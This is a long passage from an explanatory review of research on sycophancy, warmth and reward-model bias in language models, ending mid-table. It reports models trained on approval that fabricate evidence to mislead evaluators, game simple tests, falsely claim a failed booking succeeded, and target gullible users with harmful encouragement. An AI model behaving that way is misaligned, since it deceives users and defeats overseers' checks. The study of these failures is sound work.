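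Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the selected answers repeated users' factual mistakes less often and were less likely to go along with a poem's wrong attribution. During its own reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to go along with wrong attributions and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked. The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the team added a request for truthful answers before the conversation being scored.

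### Errors that raters miss

The garlic example depends heavily on how often raters notice an error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this with product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides from several models. One group of crowd-workers rated 900 texts for overall quality, and another marked ten types of error in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

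In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd-workers marked errors again, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type. The crowd-workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd-workers reported more. The comparison relies on the researchers' own judgement of what was an error, which their hypothesis could have influenced. Even so, the opposite results for cautious texts are hard to explain unless tone affected what the crowd-workers counted as an error.

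Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show whether assertiveness makes a text seem better or quality makes it seem more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive at the same rated quality, so good ratings do not require a very assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues rightly call the Llama result preliminary, because the models differed in many other ways. A better test is to compare one model before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did in 2024.

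### Hedged answers and attempts to correct the score

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that raters' bias against uncertain language makes trained models reluctant to express doubt, and that any training method that uses these ratings, including DPO, will have the same problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. It proposed two changes to PPO, the learning algorithm common in RLHF. The first adds stated confidence to the reward model's training data so that scores can reflect whether confidence matches quality. The second adjusts each score during training based on how it compares with a running average of earlier scores. Both reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy while keeping performance comparable.

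The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a standard benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. The team also tested agreement on questions that each reward model could answer correctly unaided. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

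Fein and colleagues apply their correction inside the reward model. They compare its internal activations for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, take the average difference as the direction that represents hedging, and remove that direction before the model computes a score. The corrected reward models preferred the hedged version of an answer when they had got the question wrong and the direct version when they had got it right. That is close to what a developer would want, and average accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same technique failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss.

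Corrections can also overshoot. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias can redirect optimization towards another. For instance, if "definitely" no longer raises the score, the model may learn another way to sound authoritative.

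Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the two-reply example, if the false reply counts as agreement, the deduction would be 0.1, which makes the two scores equal and leaves the false reply at its original 20%. To apply the deduction, though, a developer must recognize both the false belief and the endorsement during training. A model trained to score well might learn to agree in ways that go undetected.

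Developers can train without raters where they can check the answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies in training the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests, and lets the developer set the deduction for a wrong answer to suit the subject. For medical diagnosis it suggests deducting 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 99% confident. The rule cannot score advice about a quarrel with a friend, because there is no answer key.

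### Style and public leaderboards

Many public leaderboards have the same problem as reward models because they rank chat models by pairwise preference. A developer who wants a high rank has a reason to copy whatever style wins. AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge, therefore reports a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, has published rankings that adjust for length, formatting and sentiment. Its method adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Sharma and colleagues did with their 23 features, so that a model gets less credit for wins that its style predicts.

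Adjusting for style corrects the ranking but does not change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still train the model toward the style voters prefer. The adjustment also cannot correct for an error that voters missed if the false answer and the true one were equally long and equally cheerful. If better models happen to write more warmly, the adjustment may remove some of the credit they earned for accuracy.

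### How much preference training adds

Raters' choices can favour agreement without being its main source. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through every stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pushback, agreed with a user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference training, sycophancy rose in four of the nine combinations of model family and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and stayed level or fell in the other five. On the advice test, Tülu 3's rate rose from 48% to 75% during supervised fine-tuning and was 74% after preference training.

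Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed because they measured two different behaviours. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B". Every base model they tested did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable, so the behaviour probably comes from pretraining text. The second is abandoning an answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their answers, and every fine-tuned or preference-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did. This behaviour was already present after fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

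The base models in the other study look much less steadfast, with scores of 59% to 78% on the pushback test. The kind of pushback may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Both found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way and an OLMo model more likely to. The training recipe seems to matter more than whether it includes a preference stage.

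Yao and colleagues also show that counting changed answers can understate a user's influence on a model. Post-training made models favour their original answers by a much larger margin, so a user's claim in the prompt could influence them just as much but change fewer answers. The larger margin makes models less likely to abandon a right answer after a bad suggestion or a wrong answer after a correction.

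Raters still share some of the responsibility. In all three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, the preferred answers leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, as measured along an internal direction that the researchers had linked to sycophantic behaviour. But fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable share of those fine-tuning examples, so some of the agreeableness that enters during fine-tuning may have begun with another company's raters. Yang and colleagues could not trace it that far back. Their comparison covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest developers do not release the intermediate versions needed to repeat it on their models.

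## Experiments that retrain models for warmth or human approval

A researcher without access to a developer's intermediate versions can still take a finished model, train it further towards one goal, and compare its errors with the original's. This is the most direct test of whether training links an agreeable tone to users' false beliefs. Researchers have used it with goals including warmth, the approval of raters or users, and success in changing people's minds.

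### Retraining for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They started with 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot answers, that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, and instructed it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned each model to imitate the rewritten answers. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, because it used no raters or reward model.

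The team measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small language model, to estimate whether an answer was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data, then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

The team took test questions from four sets with known answers. They sampled 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and used all 125 from a set on conspiracy theories and disinformation. They reworded the MedQA questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

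University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* compares how the original and warm models answered a user who asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he did escape. In a medical example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model suggested that coughing can sometimes bring relief during a heart attack, a claim that most models reject.

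Error rates rose on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models had been wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the set. In a regression that adjusted for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points.

The abstract gives a much larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. The paper does not list the comparisons behind that range, and none of the averages for plain questions reaches 10 points. The range probably describes the more affected models under the less favourable conditions. A chart of averages for three of the models has a scale that extends to a loss of 25 points for Qwen but only about 6 for GPT-4o. The 7-point average is the better summary for an ordinary question with no personal remarks.

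The team also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt down or a wrong answer the user believed. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models' in each case.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
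| Any remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Among single remarks, expressions of sadness changed the gap most, while expressions of anger and happiness did not change it significantly. A kind person would perhaps be most reluctant to correct a sad user. Expressions of deference narrowed the gap, which does not fit the idea that warm models simply return users' friendliness.

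The 11-point gap for false beliefs overstates how much sycophancy the training added, because warm models also made about 7 more errors per hundred questions when the user expressed no belief. Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy by the answers that change when the user states a belief, and by that definition it accounts for roughly 4 of the 11 points.

This is surprising given the garlic example, in which rewarding warmth hardly increased errors as long as the model could be both warm and correct. Here too, a warm model could easily have named the right capital city or diagnosis. One difference is that the reward in the garlic example still favoured accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on rewritten answers rewards only imitation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people tend to soften truths and avoid contradicting others when they write warmly, so a model that learns warm language may do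 the same. Some of the plain questions, such as the one about Hitler, also invite a contradiction even though the user states no belief. This cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA and MedQA questions both rarely do so, yet TriviaQA had the smallest increase in errors and MedQA the largest.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the intended change, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models on MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. The warm models scored close to the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth training only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

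In the most informative control, the team fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This rules out the conversations themselves, or fine-tuning in general, as the main cause of the warm models' higher error rates.

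The University of Oxford concludes that warmth itself is responsible, rather than any change in tone. The paper notes more cautiously that the two sets of rewritten answers may differ in more than warmth. For example, a cold answer is also more direct, and directness alone might make a model commit to the correct answer. The team compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, but GPT-4o may have softened corrections in some of the others. If so, the models learned softer corrections from the data and not from the tone.

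Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when the user stated a false belief.

The results are better evidence about warmth than about preference training. Developers of companion apps may well use the same kind of fine-tuning, but the largest companies combine several methods and can penalize errors during training. All five models date from 2024. GPT-4o rewrote the training answers, was one of the models tested, and graded the results, although the researchers did check 470 grades against human judgements, half of them from the test of harmful requests. They also excluded most refusals, including those for lack of knowledge, so the error rates do not show whether warmth makes a model guess when it would previously have said "I don't know". They did not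 measure whether anyone believed the errors.

An informal follow-up on a public forum added a control that the Nature paper lacked, a model fine-tuned on ordinary answers with their tone unchanged. It tested the models in nine scripted conversations with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional. The warm model went along with the delusions more than the control did, and the cold model less. A model trained on the same ordinary answers with a compliment added at the start did slightly worse than the control. Adding only emoji made no clear difference. The compliment result is weak, but interesting because the content of the answers was otherwise unchanged. Telling a model to add compliments had a larger effect than training it to, possibly because the model then continues from a compliment it has just written.

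The same author had trouble reproducing the finding about false beliefs. After the user suggested a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers improved as got worse. Some of the TruthfulQA questions also seemed dubious. One asks what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, and the grader rejected a reply that said people tend to call it bad luck. The author did not have the original code and data, and acknowledged that the attempt itself might be at fault. Neither result is as strong as the evidence from the original experiment, which covered five models and roughly 440,000 graded answers, but the difficulty is a reason for a full independent replication.

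### Training on raters' approval

Raters may reward a convincing answer whether or not it is warm. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on approximations of human approval and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one answer and argued for it. The team trained it with reinforcement learning against a reward model. That reward model had learned from people's judgements of such arguments in one run and from Chatbot Arena votes in another. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote Python programs and earned a reward when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human approval because students in a pilot study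 had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer to each reading question was correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model had produced the answer. The error rate in the table is the share of all judgements that were wrong. The last two columns show how often participants accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

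| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs, so they had not become careless. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

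Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments and concluded that the retrained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and fabricated more plausible evidence. Friendliness seems to have had little to do with why evaluators accepted those answers. In one case the model made up quotations full of economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Before retraining, the model also made things up, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The retrained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied on simple tests, which the model had learned to satisfy.

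Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. Because a model cannot learn to answer correctly from such examples, it can learn to sound right instead.

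The critics then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. When they used a newer Llama model and made minor fixes, the reward hacking disappeared, but the model learned little that was useful. When they also corrected the bugs, training appeared to improve accuracy greatly. They did not rerun the other two settings. Chandna and colleagues say they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

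Evaluators did accept more of the retrained model's wrong answers, but given this critique, the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. It is better evidence that training can make a model's errors more convincing when the model has no way to work out the right answer and is still rewarded for approval. Deployed models do face questions they cannot answer, such as the birthday questions that Kalai and colleagues studied, but these do not make up seven-eighths of their training.

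### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described an earlier, related experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on the kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that a product might collect, with another language model simulating the users. The main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

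In one of the four scenarios, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot had learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded, question whether the user should travel at all, or carry on as if nothing had happened. In the other scenarios, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions, encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, and leave out the drawbacks when a user was undecided.

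As in the garlic example, the person giving the rating does not see the error. User feedback adds another problem, because the conversation reveals something about the person who will give the rating. The researchers tested this with simulated users, only some of whom would reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users traits such as gullibility. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else.

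A developer who looked only at average behaviour would miss this, because the retrained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though in the booking scenario the retrained model stopped lying but steered users away from the booking instead.

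Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what behavior training can produce when such feedback exists, but not how common that feedback is. Williams and colleagues concede that one scenario, in which users who take harmful advice have a good experience and rate the chatbot highly, is unrealistic. They also cited Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, but that evidence is weaker now that Carroll and two others have found the bugs in the experiment. The result about the 2% depends less on realistic scenarios than the other results do, since it requires only that a few users reward bad answers and that those users can be identified from the conversation.

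### Training for persuasion

Researchers can find out what makes a chatbot convincing by rewarding persuasion directly and seeing what the model does more of. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covers three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with one of 19 models about an issue. Most of the models had instructions to argue for a particular side. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final opinions between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

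For the main training method, the team used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made two open Llama models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average and raised the smaller one from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no significant difference. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, gained only 0.6 points from the reward model.

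Ordinary training by a developer can matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The team estimated that training with ten times the computing power would add only about 1.6 points. OpenAI has not described its changes in enough detail to show whether approval, warmth or something else produced the gain.

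Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model's instructions, and the results count against friendliness as the main explanation for persuasion. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique in which a campaigner listens without judgement and exchanges personal experiences with a voter. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

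The number of factual claims seems to account for much of this. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few instructions to compare. Reward-model training also increased the number of claims, with the largest increases in the models whose persuasiveness it improved most.

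The team checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This resembles Wen and colleagues' reading task, where invented statistics convinced people, and it suggests that supporting detail may make a falsehood more convincing than kind words do. In the garlic example, a false paragraph about acidity and shelf life could be more dangerous than "What a lovely thing to make!"

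The experiment does not settle that comparison, because it did not vary the warmth of the wording while keeping the claims the same. The models may have been equally polite under all eight instructions. The experiment also measured political opinions, which can shift without the person accepting any particular false statement. For example, someone might move towards supporting a policy after hearing one true argument among several false ones.

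Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come closer to testing factual belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the conspiracy. Models told to use only accurate information were far less able to promote it. That instruction restricts content and need not change how friendly the model sounds, so the result fits an explanation based on claims and evidence.

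But participants also rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more collaborative and informative than the one that debunked it, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. They may have liked the model because it convinced them, or its manner may have helped convince them. Participants gave their ratings after the conversation, so the ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations. A later correction reversed the false belief.

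### Training for warmth and accuracy together

The results for the cold models show that a model can change style without becoming less accurate, but it is still unclear whether a developer can get warmth without the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two approaches, which they did not test: rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist contradicting a client.

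The first approach depends on how the two rewards compare when a model cannot earn both. To make the plain true reply score higher in the two-reply garlic example, the developer would have to raise the value of accuracy from 1.0 to more than 1.33, or get raters to notice the error more than 40% of the time instead of 30%. Raising the value alone would also increase the penalty whenever a rater mistakes a true answer for a false one. Training can go much better with a reliable answer key, as Wen and colleagues' run with a reward for actual correctness shows. Such keys exist for exam questions and programs but not for most advice.

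The second approach is to train the model on warm replies that contradict the user. If warm writing usually avoids contradiction, the warm models may have learned to avoid it too. The training set of 1,617 conversations was a balanced mix of factual, creative, technical and other requests, and the researchers did not select it for cases in which the user was wrong. A developer could add such cases, with replies like "What a lovely idea, but please keep it in the fridge", and repeat the comparison. Sad users with false beliefs would be the hardest test, because the warm models had their largest gaps there. General benchmarks would not be enough, because the warm models passed those.

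Asking for warmth in a model's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it, but this is not a safe default either, because accuracy fell on prompts containing false beliefs in the Nature experiments.

### How often models affirm a repeated falsehood

An error gap of 7 or 11 points matters less if a developer starts from a model that almost never agrees with a false claim. Several tests from 2026 measure how often models agree with false claims to begin with, but they don't vary warmth or training.

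Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona published a study in *Scientific Reports* on how chatbots respond to repeated false claims. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that they wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to "Coffee stunts your growth", and repeated each one 50 times within a single conversation. Annotators classified the replies without knowing which model had written them. GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four replies). The other four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, stayed below 1.5%.

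GPT-3.5 affirmed more of the 100 statements when they were repeated, affirming 3 the first time and 18 the fiftieth. In some conversations it switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing. Single-question tests would miss this, although few users repeat themselves 50 times.

When the researchers used a sequence of 33 prompts that escalated from mild disagreement to insults, most models agreed less often than under repetition. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-3.5's rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, and its rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*. However, it often replied with sarcasm, which the annotators could not reliably classify.

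The researchers also showed each model its own false replies in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek corrected all of theirs, while GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%. Errors that a model corrects once the pressure stops probably don't come from missing knowledge, so the first four models' errors look more like sycophancy than hallucination. Claude corrected none of its four errors, but four cases are too few to conclude anything.

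In the University of Arizona's *Study*, senior author Marvin Slepian said that the same problems had gone unfixed during the three years of work. But GPT-4o's rate of simple repetition was less than a tenth of GPT-3.5's, which suggests that this problem had lessened. All seven models were old by the time the results appeared, so the range of 0.08% to 12.3% applies to an earlier generation.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) reports tests of five models with prompts of varying format and length. In most combinations of model, format and length, the models agreed with a false premise no more than 3% of the time. The highest rate was 8.3%, or 5 replies out of 60. Only 19 replies in the dataset agreed with the premise, and the researchers read all 19 to confirm that they did. The false premises were about facts stated in the prompt itself, so a model could look up the right answer, which is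 easier than contradicting a user from memory.

A model that rarely accepts blunt falsehoods may still accept false answers to harder questions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model can answer correctly on its own. The prompt then presents a wrong option as correct, either at the start or as a challenge after a correct answer. In one version, the user and an outside source support different wrong options, to test whether the model defers to the user in particular or to any new claim it reads. Rodriguez and colleagues' design cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because the false statement always came from the user.

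Sorting replies into those that affirm a falsehood and those that reject it also misses the replies in between. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that models respond to users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively. Its categories include replies that open with at least two phrases of praise or confirmation before hinting that something is wrong. Such a reply to the garlic question might call the plan wonderful, confirm that home-made oil tastes better, and mention in the last line that some people prefer to refrigerate it. A strict grader might count that as a correction, but a reader who stopped after the praise would still leave the jar on the counter.

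## Experiments that give people false answers in a friendly tone

A retrained model's error rate shows how often it could mislead someone, but not whether its tone makes people believe it. Researchers can isolate the effect of tone by giving one group a false answer in a plain style and another group the same answer in a friendly style.

### A conversational health assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list, received a false answer in highly or less conversational wording, and rated its credibility. Participants found the false information more credible when the wording was highly conversational. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) quotes Liao's example of a false claim, that ginger can be more effective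 than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Conversational wording could raise a claim's credibility rating without making participants believe it. If the average rose from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale, for example, most participants might still think that ginger does not cure cancer. The assistant gave every participant a false answer, so the experiment did not test whether the same wording would raise the credibility of a true answer just as much.

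Conversational wording also involves more than warmth. Sundar suggests that a chatbot's replies seem tailored because they address the user's particular question, which a reply can do without being kind. The result therefore supports an effect of chatty delivery as a whole, and warmth may explain only part of it.

Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines cannot make subjective judgements. Conversational wording made participants less likely to apply this belief, which raised their trust. This explanation is slightly odd for a claim about cancer treatment, since whether ginger works is not a matter of subjective judgement. Perhaps people think good health advice requires human understanding as well as facts.

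Liao and Sundar gave a different explanation in the abstract of an earlier conference paper, which also reports 477 participants and the same design. They wrote that conversational wording strengthened the social presence heuristic, in which the feeling of dealing with another person prompts trust. Both explanations could be true. But the researchers randomly assigned participants to a tone but not to a belief about machines, so the evidence for either explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the wording mattered.

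### A warm chatbot that was wrong half the time

*The Decision to Verify* recorded the answers that 199 participants chose for six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognized themselves in a mirror. Each page already showed an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could ask it more, search the web or consult any other source.

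The researchers had the warm chatbot rephrase the neutral chatbot's answers, which kept the claims the same. Every warm answer began "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The opening is close to the compliment in the garlic example.

The researchers estimated the effect of warmth in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it does not, and a coefficient of b multiplies the odds by exp(b). The table shows their estimates, with the conversion to odds added.

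| What the participant did | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Agreed with any answer | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Chose correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
| Chose correctly on any question | 0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |

By the first estimate, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two thirds of the warm chatbot's. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.33, and the 95% interval runs from warmth multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 1.1 to multiplying them by 3.9.

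The researchers emphasize that the effect reached significance only for wrong answers, which they consider more consequential than a general increase in agreement. But the estimates, 0.72 and 0.66, are nearly equal, and the uncertainty in each is several times larger than the gap between them. One p-value is just below .05 and the other just above it. The results fit better with warmth making people more willing to accept any answer, and they are not good evidence that it made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

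Even the general effect is uncertain. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot's answers, but the most direct test, which includes all the answers, gave a p-value of .077. Of the eight main models estimating the effect of warmth, five in the table and three about checking, only one gave a significant result. However, the estimates for agreement are all in the same direction.

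People could agree more with wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate because each question had four options, so they could be wrong without agreeing with the chatbot. If the garlic question offered three days, a month, six months and a year, a reader who switched from six months to a month because of the chatbot's friendly tone would have accepted a false answer, but would have been wrong anyway. The tone does harm when it sways readers who would otherwise have chosen three days, the correct answer. The experiment was too small to show how common such readers are, because its accuracy estimate is compatible with warmth cutting the odds of a correct choice by more than half or raising them by a third.

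The warmth estimates are harder to interpret because the statistical models adjust for each participant's trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured after the six questions. They treat this trust as a general attitude that people brought with them, but the warm chatbot might have changed it before they measured it. If warmth made people trust chatbots more, and this trust made them agree, the adjustment would remove that part of warmth's effect from the estimate. It could also distort the estimate in other ways.

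In addition, the neutral chatbot was already fairly warm. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its warmth 4.8 on average, compared with 5.7 for the warm chatbot. The researchers had not told the neutral chatbot to use any particular style, so 4.8 is roughly how friendly people found GPT-4.1 by default when it answered factual questions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding compliments and emojis to an ordinary assistant. A comparison with a cold chatbot might have found a larger effect.

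When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against it, including one who noticed that the chatbot was often wrong despite being cheerful. The researchers conclude that warmth influenced people without their noticing. This is possible, but people often leave things out of a short written answer, and warmth may have had no influence on some of the participants who didn't mention it.

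### A polite chatbot that misled people less

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite tone can instead make users less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers. They gave 196 students at Clemson University and the US military academy at West Point a hard quiz of 30 questions, each with four options. 76 students worked alone, 68 had help from a neutral chatbot and 52 from a polite one. The chatbot was a simulation that showed prepared answers, 21 true and 9 false, and each false answer matched one of the four options.

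The published acceptance figures make sense only as shares of all 30 questions. The neutral group followed the chatbot to a right answer on 64% of questions and scored 68% on the whole quiz, so it got only about 4% of questions right without following the chatbot. The table uses this reading to convert the shares into numbers of questions.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 21 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
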